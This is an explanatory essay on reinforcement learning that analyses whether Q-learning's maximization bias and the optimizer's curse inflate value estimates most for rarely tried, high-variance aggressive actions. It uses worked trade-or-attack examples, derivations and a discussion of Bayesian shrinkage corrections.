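# Why value overestimation concentrates on rarely tried, high-variance aggressive actions

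## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many such agents keep an estimate of what each action is worth and usually take the action with the highest estimate. The estimates rest on limited and noisy experience, so the highest of them tends to be too high. According to one argument, this error is largest for attacks, defections and escalations, because agents try these rarely and their payoffs vary a great deal. If that is right, an agent can start fights it would do better to avoid, even though nothing in its goals favours fighting.

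The question has some practical importance. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of AI agents already do work ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. They use "conflict" for cases in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate. A systematic error in how agents value attacks could cause such a failure.

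### How the agent learns

Suppose an agent trades with a neighbour nearly every day and has raided it only a few times. After each day, the agent receives a reward, a single number equal to the goods it gained minus the goods it lost. A failed raid can make the reward negative.

An action value is the expected total reward from taking an action in a given situation and acting well afterwards. It is a better guide to whether raiding is worthwhile than one day's reward, because a raid may go well by luck or bring revenge a week later. The raid's action value takes that revenge into account. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definition, in which rewards count for less the further in the future they are.

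The agent cannot observe an action value, so it estimates the value from the rewards it has seen. In the simplest case, the estimate is the average reward over all the times the agent has tried the action. The number of tries is the sample count, n. An average over a hundred days of trading is fairly accurate, but a handful of raids is too few for a good estimate. The standard error measures the typical size of the estimate's error. For an average, it equals σ/√n, where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of single payoffs. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many trials.

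An agent that prefers trade still raids sometimes, mostly because of exploration, which means trying actions other than the one that currently looks best. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a common rule in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. If there are two actions and ε is 10%, an agent that rates trade higher will raid on about one day in twenty. Any action that looks second-best gets few samples under this rule, whether or not it is aggressive.

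Plain averages are enough if each day stands alone. If today's raid changes tomorrow's situation, the agent needs a rule that also counts what comes after. The best-known one is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Term by term:

- Q(s, a) is the estimate for action a in situation s, for example raiding on a morning when the neighbour is off guard. The arrow means "becomes".
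- r is the reward that the raid has just brought.
- s′ is the situation that follows, perhaps one with an angry neighbour, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among all the actions a′ available there.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks this future amount.
- r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target, the number towards which the estimate moves.
- η, the learning rate, is the fraction of the distance to the target that the estimate covers in one step.

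Suppose the estimate for raiding is 6. A raid brings a reward of 5, and the highest estimate for the morning after is 4. With γ = 0.9, the target is 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6, 2.6 above the old estimate. With η = 0.1, the new estimate is 6 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 6.26.

Because of the "max", the target includes the highest estimate for the next situation. Chen and colleagues explain that the highest estimate would be biased upwards even if every estimate were nearly right on average. Q-learning eventually reaches the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and lowers the learning rate on a suitable schedule. The argument concerns the time before that, which can be long. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025) remark in *ADDQ* that convergence often becomes visible only after millions of updates.

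### The five premises

The title after each premise names the section that tests it.

1. The highest of several noisy estimates is, on average, too high. (*How choosing the highest estimate creates overestimation, and which action supplies it*)
2. This error grows with the variance of an estimate and shrinks with its sample count. (The same section, and for Q-learning *Which action's value Q-learning inflates*)
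3. Aggressive actions have erratic payoffs and few trials. (*Whether attacks are rarely tried and erratic in payoff*)
4. So the agent overestimates the values of aggressive actions most. (*Which action's value Q-learning inflates* and *How learning from one's own choices makes the same actions look worse than they are*)
5. The agent acts on those values. (*Learning from fixed data, where mistaken estimates go uncorrected*, *What happens when Q-learners play each other* and *Why agents that choose to attack tend to have been too optimistic*)

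Premise 1 is an elementary statistical result, which Murphy writes as an inequality. For a set of random scores, the expected value of the largest score is at least as great as the largest of the expected values.

The evidence for premise 2 comes from experiments that raise or lower the noise. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), the highest estimate from an existing method, Order Q, reached 40 when the rewards had a standard deviation of 5, and 150 when it was 20. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) reduced the noise instead in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*. Their agent crossed a 3×3 grid where every step short of the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. The starting position was worth about 0.36, but ordinary Q-learning estimated it at about 14.75. When they replaced each raw reward with a running average of past rewards,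 the overestimate of about 14 became an underestimate of about 1.4.

This is good evidence that noise causes overestimation, but much weaker evidence for premise 4, which is about *which action* gets the error, because every action in the grid is equally noisy. A formula from Döring and colleagues has the same limitation. They consider a choice among k actions whose rewards all have spread σ, each tried about N times, and prove that the value of reaching that choice is overestimated by at least an amount proportional to σ√(log k)/√N. Overestimation grows with spread and shrinks with more trials, as premise 2 requires. But the formula describes the set of k actions as a whole. Concluding that the noisiest action in a mixed set gets most of the error requires a further step, and it is far from obvious that the step is sound.

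Premise 1 alone predicts no extra attacks, so the argument needs a further premise. As Döring and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every estimate does not change what the agent does. An agent that overrates trade and attack equally still trades when it should.

Premise 5 is that these agents choose the action with the highest estimate. It belongs on the list because choosing this way favors actions whose values are overestimated. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) remarks that an agent that explores by its current estimates tends to pick actions with larger upward biases, and that this makes its exploration worse. Whether the extra trials then correct the overestimates depends on whether the agent is still collecting data.

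### What makes an action aggressive

An aggressive action is a move that seeks gain at another party's expense and may provoke a damaging response. It can be an attack, a defection (breaking off cooperation for private gain) or an escalation. The definition leaves out variance and frequency because if "aggressive" simply meant "risky", premise 3 would be true by definition, and the argument would be about gambling in general.

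Under the current definition, premise 3 can be false. A baron who takes a toll from every passing cart under threat of force acts aggressively, but he does so daily and earns a steady income. A merchant who sends one ship a year to an unknown port makes a rare, high-variance bet without harming anyone.

*A normative theory of social conflict* (2023) shows the same thing in a formal model where two agents each choose to attack or defend. If both defend, both receive nothing. If one attacks and the other defends, the attacker always wins and gains 1, and the defender takes a loss. This attack comes at the defender's expense, but its payoff has no variance. If both attack, they fight, and each agent's chance of winning depends on their relative strength. How much an attack's payoff varies therefore depends on what the opponent does.

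### Three meanings of "overestimated"

"The agent overestimates attack" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from switching between these meanings. Here, Q is an estimate of an action's value and q is its true value.

Overestimation can mean that the estimate for attack is too high on average across everything that might have happened to the agent, whether or not it goes on to attack; that is, the mean of Q(attack) exceeds q(attack). Noise alone does not cause this. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) gives the example of an agent that alternates between two actions on a fixed schedule. At any fixed time, the sample mean of each action's rewards is correct on average. A large standard error makes the estimate for attack unreliable in both directions.

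It can also mean that the estimate is too high *when the agent chooses attack*. This can be true even when the first claim is false, because an agent is more likely to choose an action when it happens to overestimate that action's value. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Shin and colleagues prove that choosing this way pushes the bias up, while sampling more of what has done well pushes the estimate for any given action down, so the net error can be positive or negative.

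Overestimation can also mean that the highest estimate in a situation exceeds the highest true value there, even if the two belong to different actions. This is the maximization bias. In *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, van Hasselt (2013) studies how the largest of several sample averages overestimates, on average, the largest of the true means. This bias also enters the Q-learning target. Murphy treats "optimizer's curse" and "maximization bias" as two names for one problem, which is harmless in most contexts, but the argument about attacks requires distinguishing them.

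For example, suppose trade is worth 1 and attack is worth 0, but an agent estimates them at 1 and 1.5. The agent attacks, and its estimate for that action is too high by 1.5. The same estimate exceeds the best true value available by only 0.5, because trade is worth 1. One agent's estimates don't show whether agents in the same position overestimate attack on average, since another agent with different luck might have estimated it at −1.5.

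The argument shifts between these meanings. Premise 1 is about the highest estimate, whichever action it belongs to. Premise 4 reads most naturally as a claim about attack's own estimate, on average. The claim about occasions when the agent chooses attack is enough to support the picture of an agent that raids and then regrets it, and it is the easiest of the three to defend for attack in particular.

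### The trade-or-attack example

One set of numbers makes it possible to check each step. The agent has traded on 100 days and raided on 9.

| | Trade | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| True action value | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff spread (σ) | 1 | 6 |
| Sample count (n) | 100 | 9 |
| Standard error (σ/√n) | 0.1 | 2 |

Trade is the better action: its true value is 1 higher than that of a raid. As an example of the spreads, a trade might bring 0 or 2 with equal chance, and a raid +6 or −6 with equal chance. The payoff of a raid includes everything that results from it, including losses and the neighbour's response.

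The standard error for attack is 20 times the one for trade. Attack's more variable payoffs account for a factor of 6, and its fewer trials account for a factor of about 3.3. The agent would have to attack 3,600 times to estimate the value of attack as precisely as it estimates the value of trade.

The example takes premise 3 as given, which favours the argument. It also makes some simplifications. Each day is treated separately, so the target includes nothing from the next day. With a learning rate of 1/n at the nth trial, the Q-learning update then produces the plain average of the rewards. The errors are independent and, where their shape matters, follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A schedule fixed the counts of 100 and 9 in advance, which rules out the hot stove effect, in which an agent gives up on an action after bad early results and goes on underrating it.

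Finally, the argument is restricted to a neighbour that does not learn and whose behaviour never changes. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learning would settle on the best response to opponents with fixed strategies, but it is not guaranteed to settle at all when every agent is learning. A neighbour that adapted to being raided would change the true value of attack while the agent was still estimating it.

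## How choosing the highest estimate creates overestimation, and which action supplies it

Suppose two options are both worth zero, and each one's estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is too high on average. It equals −1 only when both estimates are −1, which happens a quarter of the time, and +1 otherwise, so its average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that goes by the higher estimate therefore overestimates the value of its choice by 0.5 on average.

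The same thing happens with any number of options, as long as each estimate is unbiased. Let c be the action the agent chooses, which is the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the action that is truly best. With Q for estimates and q for true values, as before, every case satisfies

Q(c) − q(c) ≥ Q(c) − q(b) ≥ Q(b) − q(b)

The first inequality holds because no action is worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than Q(c). When each term is averaged over the random errors in the estimates, the right-hand term is zero because the estimate for b is unbiased. The middle term averages to the maximization bias, which therefore cannot be negative. The left-hand term averages to the optimizer's curse, which is at least as large as the maximization bias. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives this proof, which requires no assumption about the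 shape of the errors or about which estimates are noisier.

Van Hasselt adds that the maximization bias is zero exactly when the truly best action always has the highest estimate. With normally distributed errors, another action has some chance of getting the highest estimate, so the bias is always positive, though it may be tiny.

That settles premise 1. It leaves open how large the error is and which action it belongs to.

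### How large the error is

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They measure it by expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. In their simplest case, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors.

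It rises slowly with the number of options. For two equal options it is 0.56, for four 1.03 and for ten 1.54. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a ceiling for K equal options with standard error s:

expected disappointment ≤ s√(2 ln K)

For ten options and s = 1, the ceiling is about 2.15 and the true value is 1.54, but the two converge as K grows. Squaring the number of options raises the ceiling by only about 41%, while doubling the standard error doubles it. For an agent with a handful of actions, the standard error therefore affects overestimation much more than the number of actions does.

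Equal true values are the worst case. When one option is clearly better, the agent usually picks it, and an option that the agent picks every time has an unbiased estimate. Smith and Winkler tested this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but the disappointment figures they published were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, blamed an error in their simulation and supplied new ones:

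| Separation Δ (in standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction matters for the argument about attacks because a gap of one standard error removes about a third of the disappointment, not the roughly three quarters implied by the original figures.

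### Each action's share

All the options in Smith and Winkler's cases are equally noisy, so each contributes equally to the overestimation when their true values are equal. This symmetry doesn't apply to attack and trade, because one is noisier than the other. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing*, write the expected highest estimate as a sum with one term per action, and the overestimation splits up in the same way. An action's share is the probability that the agent chooses it, multiplied by the average error in its estimate when the agent does.

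For two actions with independent normal errors, the shares have a simple formula. Let the standard errors be s₁ and s₂, let δ be the gap between the true values, and define θ by θ² = s₁² + s₂². Then action i supplies

share of action i = (sᵢ²/θ) φ(δ/θ)

where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at x. The derivation takes four steps, here for attack as the worse action:

1. The agent attacks when attack's error exceeds trade's error by more than δ. Call the difference between the two errors D. It is normal, with mean zero and standard deviation θ.
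2. A large D could come from a high error for attack or a low one for trade. On average the two errors account for D in proportion to their variances, so attack's error averages (s₂²/θ²)D, where s₂ is attack's standard error.
3. The average of D, counting zero whenever D falls short of δ, is θφ(δ/θ). This is a standard integral of the bell curve.
4. Multiplying the two gives (s₂²/θ)φ(δ/θ).

The same steps for trade give the same expression with s₁² in place of s₂². The two shares add up to θφ(δ/θ). For two equal options with standard errors of 1, the sum is √2 × 0.399 = 0.56, which matches Smith and Winkler's figure.

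Since θ and δ are the same for both actions, each action's share of the overestimation is proportional to its squared standard error, s². For plain averages, s² is σ²/n, the variance of an action's payoffs divided by its sample count. This is the exact form of premise 2, and it adds the step missing from the formula of Döring and colleagues, where every action was equally noisy. If two actions are tried equally often, one with double the payoff spread has four times the share, while with equal spread, one with half the trials has only twice the share.

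A more general result supports the same conclusion, though it does not divide up the error. Russo and Zou prove that, when the estimates have unequal variances, the upper bound on expected disappointment scales with the square root of the average variance of the selected estimate. Noise in an option that the agent never picks does not contribute to this average.

The proportional rule is no longer exact with three or more actions. By Stein's lemma, each action's share is its squared standard error times the probability density of a tie for first place between it and the best of the others. With only two actions, this density is the same for each because a tie involves both. With more, a very noisy action can contribute almost nothing if its value is too low for its estimate to come near the top.

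### The example solved

In the trade-or-attack example, trade is worth 1 with a standard error of 0.1, and attack is worth 0 with a standard error of 2, so θ = √(0.01 + 4) ≈ 2.0025. The gap of 1 between their values is about half of θ, and the height of the bell curve at that point is 0.352.

- Attack supplies (4/2.0025) × 0.352 ≈ 0.703.
- Trade supplies (0.01/2.0025) × 0.352 ≈ 0.002.

Attack's share is 400 times as large as trade's. Attack's more variable payoffs account for a factor of 36, and its fewer trials account for a factor of about 11.

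The agent attacks when D exceeds 1, which happens in about 31% of runs. In those runs, it overestimates attack's value by an average of 0.703/0.309 ≈ 2.3, which is attack's share divided by the probability of attacking. Because attack's estimate is unbiased over all runs, it must be too low on average in the runs where the agent trades, by exactly enough to cancel the total overestimate.

| Average error in the estimate for | Runs in which the agent attacks (31%) | Runs in which it trades (69%) | All runs |
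|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +2.28 | −1.02 | 0 |
| Trade | −0.006 | +0.003 | 0 |

So whether agents of this kind "overestimate attack" depends on which agents one looks at. Someone who studied only the raiders would find that they had expected a gain of about 2.3 from an action worth nothing. Someone who studied the traders would find them too gloomy about raiding, by about 1.0. Across both groups there is no error on average. (This last point relies on the example's fixed sample counts.)

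Premise 4 is therefore false as a claim about attack's average estimate, even in the example built to favor it, but it is true by a wide margin as a claim about attack's estimate when the agent attacks.

This solution supports only that limited conclusion, because the formula does not depend on which action is better. If attack were worth 2 rather than 0, the gap between the two actions' values would still be 1 and attack would still supply 0.703 of overestimation, but the agent would trade when it should attack in 31% of runs. Noise in the estimate of attack's value can therefore make the agent attack too often or too rarely.

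An agent can also attack by mistake without overestimating attack. The 31% figure depends only on the gap and on θ, and θ stays the same if the two standard errors are swapped. An agent that knew precisely what raids were worth but was very unsure about trade would raid by mistake just as often, because it would sometimes underrate trade. *Extreme Population Selection under Multistage Sampling design With Applications* (2026) warns that when two true values are close, the inferior option is likely to come out on top if its estimate has the larger variance. That is right, but with two options the danger is equally great if the better option's estimate has the larger variance.

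### Why 0.705 and 0.40 are both correct

The total overestimation in the example is 0.703 + 0.002 ≈ 0.705. The maximization bias is smaller, about 0.40, because the highest estimate averages about 1.40 and the best true value is 1.

The first figure measures the optimizer's curse. The second measures the maximization bias, which compares the same estimate with the best action's true value. In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how firms should read the results of product experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show that the two always differ by the regret, the true value lost by choosing the wrong option. Here the agent chooses wrongly in 31% of runs and loses 1 each time, so the average regret is 0.31. Subtracting it from the first figure gives the second (0.705 − 0.309 ≈ 0.40).

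Smith and Winkler's misprinted figures seem to come from measuring the maximization bias instead of the disappointment, which is an easy mistake to make. The maximization bias is the disappointment minus the regret. With their three options at a separation of 2, the agent chooses wrongly 8% of the time, nearly always picking the middle option and losing 2, so the regret is about 0.16. Subtracting that from the corrected disappointment of 0.21 leaves 0.05, the number first printed. The other rows agree to within about 0.01.

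When an agent raids and gets less than it expected, the relevant total is 0.705, because it measures that shortfall. The smaller figure matters when a learner uses the highest estimate to update other estimates, as Q-learning does.

### Where the concentration fails

A large enough gap removes the overestimation. The next table keeps the standard errors of the example and lowers the true value of attack.

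| Gap between trade and attack | Chance that the agent attacks | Overestimate of attack when it does | Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 31% | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 16% | 3.0 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 4.7 | 0.11 |

At a gap of 10, about five standard errors, the agent attacks in roughly three runs out of ten million. Attack still supplies 400 times as much overestimation as trade, but both amounts are negligible. In the few runs where the agent does attack, it has greatly overestimated attack's value, because a smaller error would not have closed the gap.

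The size of the maximization bias depends on the gap between the best action and the rest, measured in standard errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports simulations in which the bias collapses once the best action is one unit ahead. In the trade-or-attack example the gap is also one unit, but the bias only halves, from 0.80 to 0.40, because one unit is half of attack's standard error. The mechanism therefore has little effect on ruinous attacks and mostly affects attacks that are slightly worse than peace.

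When the two actions have equal standard errors, overestimation remains but is no longer concentrated in one of them. If attack and trade both had a standard error of 2, with the gap still at 1, the total overestimation would be 1.06, and each action would supply 0.53. A rarely tried action can also have a small standard error if its payoffs vary little. If attack's payoffs had a spread of only 0.3, nine trials would be enough to match trade's standard error of 0.1.

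Correlated errors can reduce overestimation. In the earlier example, two worthless options each had an estimate of +1 or −1. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the higher one is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, so it averages zero and the bias disappears. Ben-Haim's notes include Smith and Winkler's example of rival plans for developing one oil field, which may all rest on the same estimate of how much oil is there. An agent's estimates for trade and attack could share an error if both depended on how rich it believes the neighbor to be. With standard errors of 2 for both actions, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the total overestimation from 1.06 to 0.19.

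A shared error cancels only if it is about the same size in both estimates. In the main example, trade's error is so small that even a perfect correlation between the two errors would lower attack's contribution only from 0.70 to 0.69.

The agent will attack far more often than the two-action example suggests if it has many rarely tried ways to attack and only one familiar peaceful option. Suppose it could raid several neighbors, every raid is truly worth 0, and it has tried each one nine times. At least one raid will look better than trade in about 67% of runs with three targets, and in about 96% with nine. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post, describes the same problem with ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label reading 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are very noisy, and the highest reads 60. *Decision System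 Engineering* (2026) cites the general result that a selector that ignores differences in noise picks too few options from the low-variance group.

### Shrinking the noisy estimates

An obvious repair is to subtract the expected error from the winning estimate. The trouble is that the error depends on the gap, which the agent does not know. Nor can a cleverer formula get around this. As *Estimation after selection from bivariate normal population using LINEX loss function* (2019) recalls, Putter and Rubinstein showed in 1968 that no unbiased estimator exists for the mean of a normal population selected in this way. (Double estimation, which uses separate data to choose an action and to evaluate it, has a bias of its own as an estimate of the best true value.)

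Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It requires a prior: a statement, made before looking at the data, of what values such actions tend to have. If the prior is a bell curve with mean m and spread τ, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = w × raw estimate + (1 − w) × m, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

A noisier raw estimate gets a smaller weight w, so the correction pulls it further towards m. Suppose the agent's prior has m = 0 and τ = 1 for both actions. Then w is 0.99 for trade and 0.2 for attack. If raids have averaged 2.5 so far, their corrected estimate is only 0.5, so the agent keeps trading.

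The correction works because a corrected estimate is the average true value across all the situations in which the agent would have seen the same data. The agent's choice depends only on those data, so choosing the highest corrected estimate cannot pick out any luck that the estimate has not already allowed for. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, prove a version of this for product experiments at Meta. In their simulation of 10,000 experiments, the raw estimates for those that passed a significance test were too high, while the corrected estimates were right on average.

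In the trade-or-attack example, the correction cuts mistaken attacks from 31% of runs to under 1%. But when the agent does attack, it still overestimates the attack's value by about 1.1. The guarantee applies to the average over all the situations the prior describes, and this example, with an attack worth exactly 0 and a trade worth exactly 1, is only one of them.

If all estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinking them preserves their order, so it lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choices. This fits the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark, in his 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. When the noise is unequal, though, taking raw estimates at face value can also lead to bad decisions, because the agent ignores its knowledge that its estimate for attack rests on nine erratic raids.

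Shrinking the estimates also makes the agent miss good attacks. If attack is truly worth 2 and trade 1, an agent that uses raw estimates chooses attack, the correct action, in 69% of runs. An agent that shrinks them with the prior above does so in about 8%. *Decision System Engineering* also notes that, in general, an evaluator that shrinks noisy estimates no longer favors the noisy options.

The correction then depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, shrinking by a uniform rule did worse as the true average moved away from the assumed one. When a few true effects were extremely large, it did worse than no correction. Their own method shrinks extreme estimates less. On 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated, the raw estimates differed from the repeat result by an average of 1.28 thousandths, compared with 1.12 for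 uniform shrinking and 1.01 for their method. But Meta could learn a prior from a large stock of earlier experiments, which an agent that has raided nine times does not have.

An inaccurate prior distorts the noisiest estimate most, because that estimate relies most on the prior. Suppose the agent's prior puts the average value of any action at 3, with the same spread of 1. Trade's estimate hardly moves, but Attack's rises to 2.4 on average, and the agent attacks in more than 99.9% of runs, compared with 31% with no correction.

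Ordinary Q-learning has no explicit prior, but its starting estimates can act as one. With a learning rate of 1/n, the first reward replaces the starting estimate. With a constant rate of 0.1, the starting estimate still has 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the weight after nine raids, but almost none after a hundred days of trade. Setting every estimate high at first is a common way to encourage exploration. With a constant rate, it leaves the agent too optimistic about attack for much longer than about trade, even if no raid brings a lucky result.

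## Which action's value Q-learning inflates

The trade-or-attack example treats each day separately, and its estimate for attack is right on average over all runs. But when today's action affects tomorrow's options, the Q-learning target includes the highest estimate for the next situation. That highest estimate is biased upward, and the bias passes into the estimate for today's action.

Q-learning inflates the value of the action that leads to a set of noisy choices, rather than the values of the noisy choices themselves. It can therefore badly overestimate an action with perfectly steady payoffs if the choices that follow are noisy, while adding no inflation of this kind to an erratic action that ends the game. For an attack, the inflation depends largely on the choices the agent has afterward.

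### The two-state example

A small example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook isolates the effect. The agent starts in state A, where it can go right or left. Going right ends the game with no reward. Going left also brings no reward but leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the game with a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worth −0.1 and going right 0, so the agent should go right.

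Suppose B has ten actions, every estimate starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and γ is 1. The table shows five games in which an agent goes left, with rewards made up for illustration.

| Game | Highest estimate in B on arrival | New estimate for left | Action tried in B | Reward | New estimate for that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No. 1 | −0.8 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | No. 2 | +1.2 | 0.12 |
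| 3 | 0.12 | 0.012 | No. 2 | −0.5 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.058 | 0.017 | No. 2 | −0.9 | −0.038 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.015 | No. 3 | −0.2 | −0.02 |

The agent has lost 1.2 in total, yet it rates left at 0.015 and right at 0, so it will go left again. The lucky reward in game 2 raised the estimate for action 2, and in game 3 that estimate became the target for left. Two bad rewards then corrected the estimate for action 2. They did much less to correct the estimate for left, because its target is always the highest of the ten estimates, and seven untried actions are still at 0.

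Part of this comes from the starting estimates, which are slightly too high. The rest comes from taking the maximum and would remain if every estimate started at the correct −0.1. Suppose the agent tries all ten actions equally often and uses plain averages. After n trials of each, the highest estimate is on average about 1.54/√n above −0.1, so it stays above zero until n reaches about 237, which takes nearly 2,400 visits to B. Each of the ten estimates in B is still right on average, because the game ends there and the targets contain only a reward.

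In Sutton and Barto's own simulation, Q-learning agents at first went left much more often than right. Exploration forced them to go left 5% of the time, and even late in training they did so about five percentage points more often than that. The constant learning rate of 0.1 helps to explain why the preference lasted. It keeps replacing old rewards with new ones, so an estimate never becomes more accurate than an average of about 19 rewards. (With such a rate, trade's 100 trials in the main example would be worth no more than 19.)

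### How large the inflation is

The lower bound of Döring and colleagues, given earlier without its constants, applies to examples of this shape. For k equally good follow-up actions with normally distributed rewards, the estimate for the action leading to them is too high by at least

γσ√(log k) / (√(π log 2) √N)

on average, where the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a raid starts a war in which the agent can choose among ten tactics. Each tactic has a payoff spread of 6, the agent has tried each nine times, and γ is 1. The formula gives an inflation of 6 × 1.517/(1.476 × 3), or about 2.1. If the agent tries every tactic nine times and only then updates its estimate for the raid, the exact figure is higher, about 3.1, because the highest of the ten tactic estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too high and the standard error is 2.

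An agent that updates as it goes along overestimates the raid's value more, because with a learning rate of 1/n its estimate averages all past targets, including early ones based on one or two trials of each tactic. If it updates after each round of ten tactics, the inflation after nine rounds is about 4.8.

When k is 1, the formula gives zero, which is the exact value. Taking the maximum doesn't inflate the value of a raid with only one possible follow-up, however erratic that follow-up is, because there is nothing to choose between. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2016) cites an older formula with the same property, published by Thrun and Schwartz in 1993. For m equally good actions with errors distributed uniformly between −ε and +ε, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), which is zero for one action and about 0.82γε for ten.

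The bound of Döring and colleagues requires a learning rate of 1/n and assumes that at most one follow-up action has been tried more than N times. The proof also compares averages whose sample counts are given in advance, so it fits an agent with a fixed schedule better than one that keeps returning to actions that have done well.

If some follow-up actions are noisier than others, the share formula from the previous section shows which ones cause the overestimation. That overestimation still inflates the estimate for the action that led to them.

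### Attacks that open choices and attacks that end the game

The argument about aggression applies best to an attack that is followed by many unfamiliar choices. In the war with ten tactics, each tactic is truly worth 0 and its estimate has a standard error of 2. If peace is worth 1 and leads to nothing uncertain, the estimate for attack averages about 3.1, although attack is worth 0. The agent then prefers attack in about 97% of runs, compared with 31% when a raid was a single gamble.

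Here the estimated value of attacking is too high on average across all runs, not only those where the agent attacks, so premise 4 holds in its most natural sense.

Rarity also matters more than the example suggests, because nine trials of each of ten tactics would take 90 wars. An agent that has fought only nine wars could have tried nine tactics once each. Every estimate would then have a standard error of 6, and the estimated value of attacking would be inflated by about 8.9. An agent that rarely attacks also rarely sees what follows an attack, so even the ordinary choices it faces afterward are unfamiliar.

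The inflation also spreads to earlier actions. Suppose that moving troops to the border brings no reward and leads to the choice between peace and this war. The best true value at the border is 1, but the highest estimate there averages about 3.1. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for moving the troops is therefore about 1.9 too high. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver point out more generally that repeated updating of this kind spreads wrong information about which situations are better than others.

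If a raid ends relations for good, whether it succeeds or fails, its target is just its payoff. That target includes no maximum over later action values, so the raid's estimated value is right on average. Peace continues the game, so peace is the action whose value can be inflated.

Whether this makes the agent more peaceful depends on where the noise is. Suppose a day of trade earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, so that trading forever is worth 10. A final raid is worth 9, and its estimate has a standard error of 2 from earlier games. When the agent rates the raid above 10, the target for trade rises too, because the agent can trade today and raid tomorrow. Once the estimates settle, the one for trade is about 0.36 too high on average. This doesn't change any decisions, because the estimate for trade rises by only 90% of the amount by which the raid's estimate exceeds 10. The raid still has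 the higher estimate in the same 31% of runs.

The bias favours peace when peace leads to noisy choices of its own. Suppose trading today gives the agent a choice of ten unfamiliar ventures tomorrow, all equally good and each estimated with a standard error of 2. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 3.1 on average, which, with a discount factor of 0.9, inflates the value of trade by about 0.9 × 3.1 = 2.8. A raid that ends the episode has no later choices to inflate its value, so it could be worth 2 more than trade and still look worse on average, leading the agent to choose war too rarely.

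The example of Döring and colleagues has this symmetry. Their agent can go left or right, and each side leads to its own set of noisy actions. The left side is better, but Q-learning can rate the right side higher for a long time if it has noisier rewards or more actions. The mathematics is the same whichever side involves a fight, so the overestimation depends on whether attack or peace leads to more choices that the agent knows poorly.

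### When every action leads to the same situation

Many models of conflict are repeated games with a single state, so the agent faces the same choice every day, whatever it did the day before. Every action's target then includes the same maximum, which inflates all the estimates equally once the agent has updated each of them enough times.

Suppose the agent in the main example chooses between trade and attack every day, with γ = 0.9, and goes over its existing data until its estimates settle. Each estimate is then the action's average payoff plus 0.9 times the highest estimate. In expectation, the higher of the two average payoffs is about 1.40, whereas the better action's true payoff is 1. Summed over all future days with discounting, this makes the highest estimate about 14, compared with a true value of 10.

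| | True action value | Average estimate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Attack | 9 | 12.6 | 3.6 |

The agent overestimates both actions by a large amount, but the gap between its two estimates is still 1 on average. In each run, that gap equals the difference between the two average payoffs, so the agent attacks by mistake in 31% of runs, the same rate as when each day stood alone. Finding that the agent overrates attack by 3.6 in such a game would therefore not be evidence that Q-learning makes it aggressive.

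The inflation is equal only if the agent has updated both actions often enough. When it updates attack rarely, attack's estimate is based on old targets. The direction of the error depends on whether the highest estimate has risen or fallen since those targets were computed.

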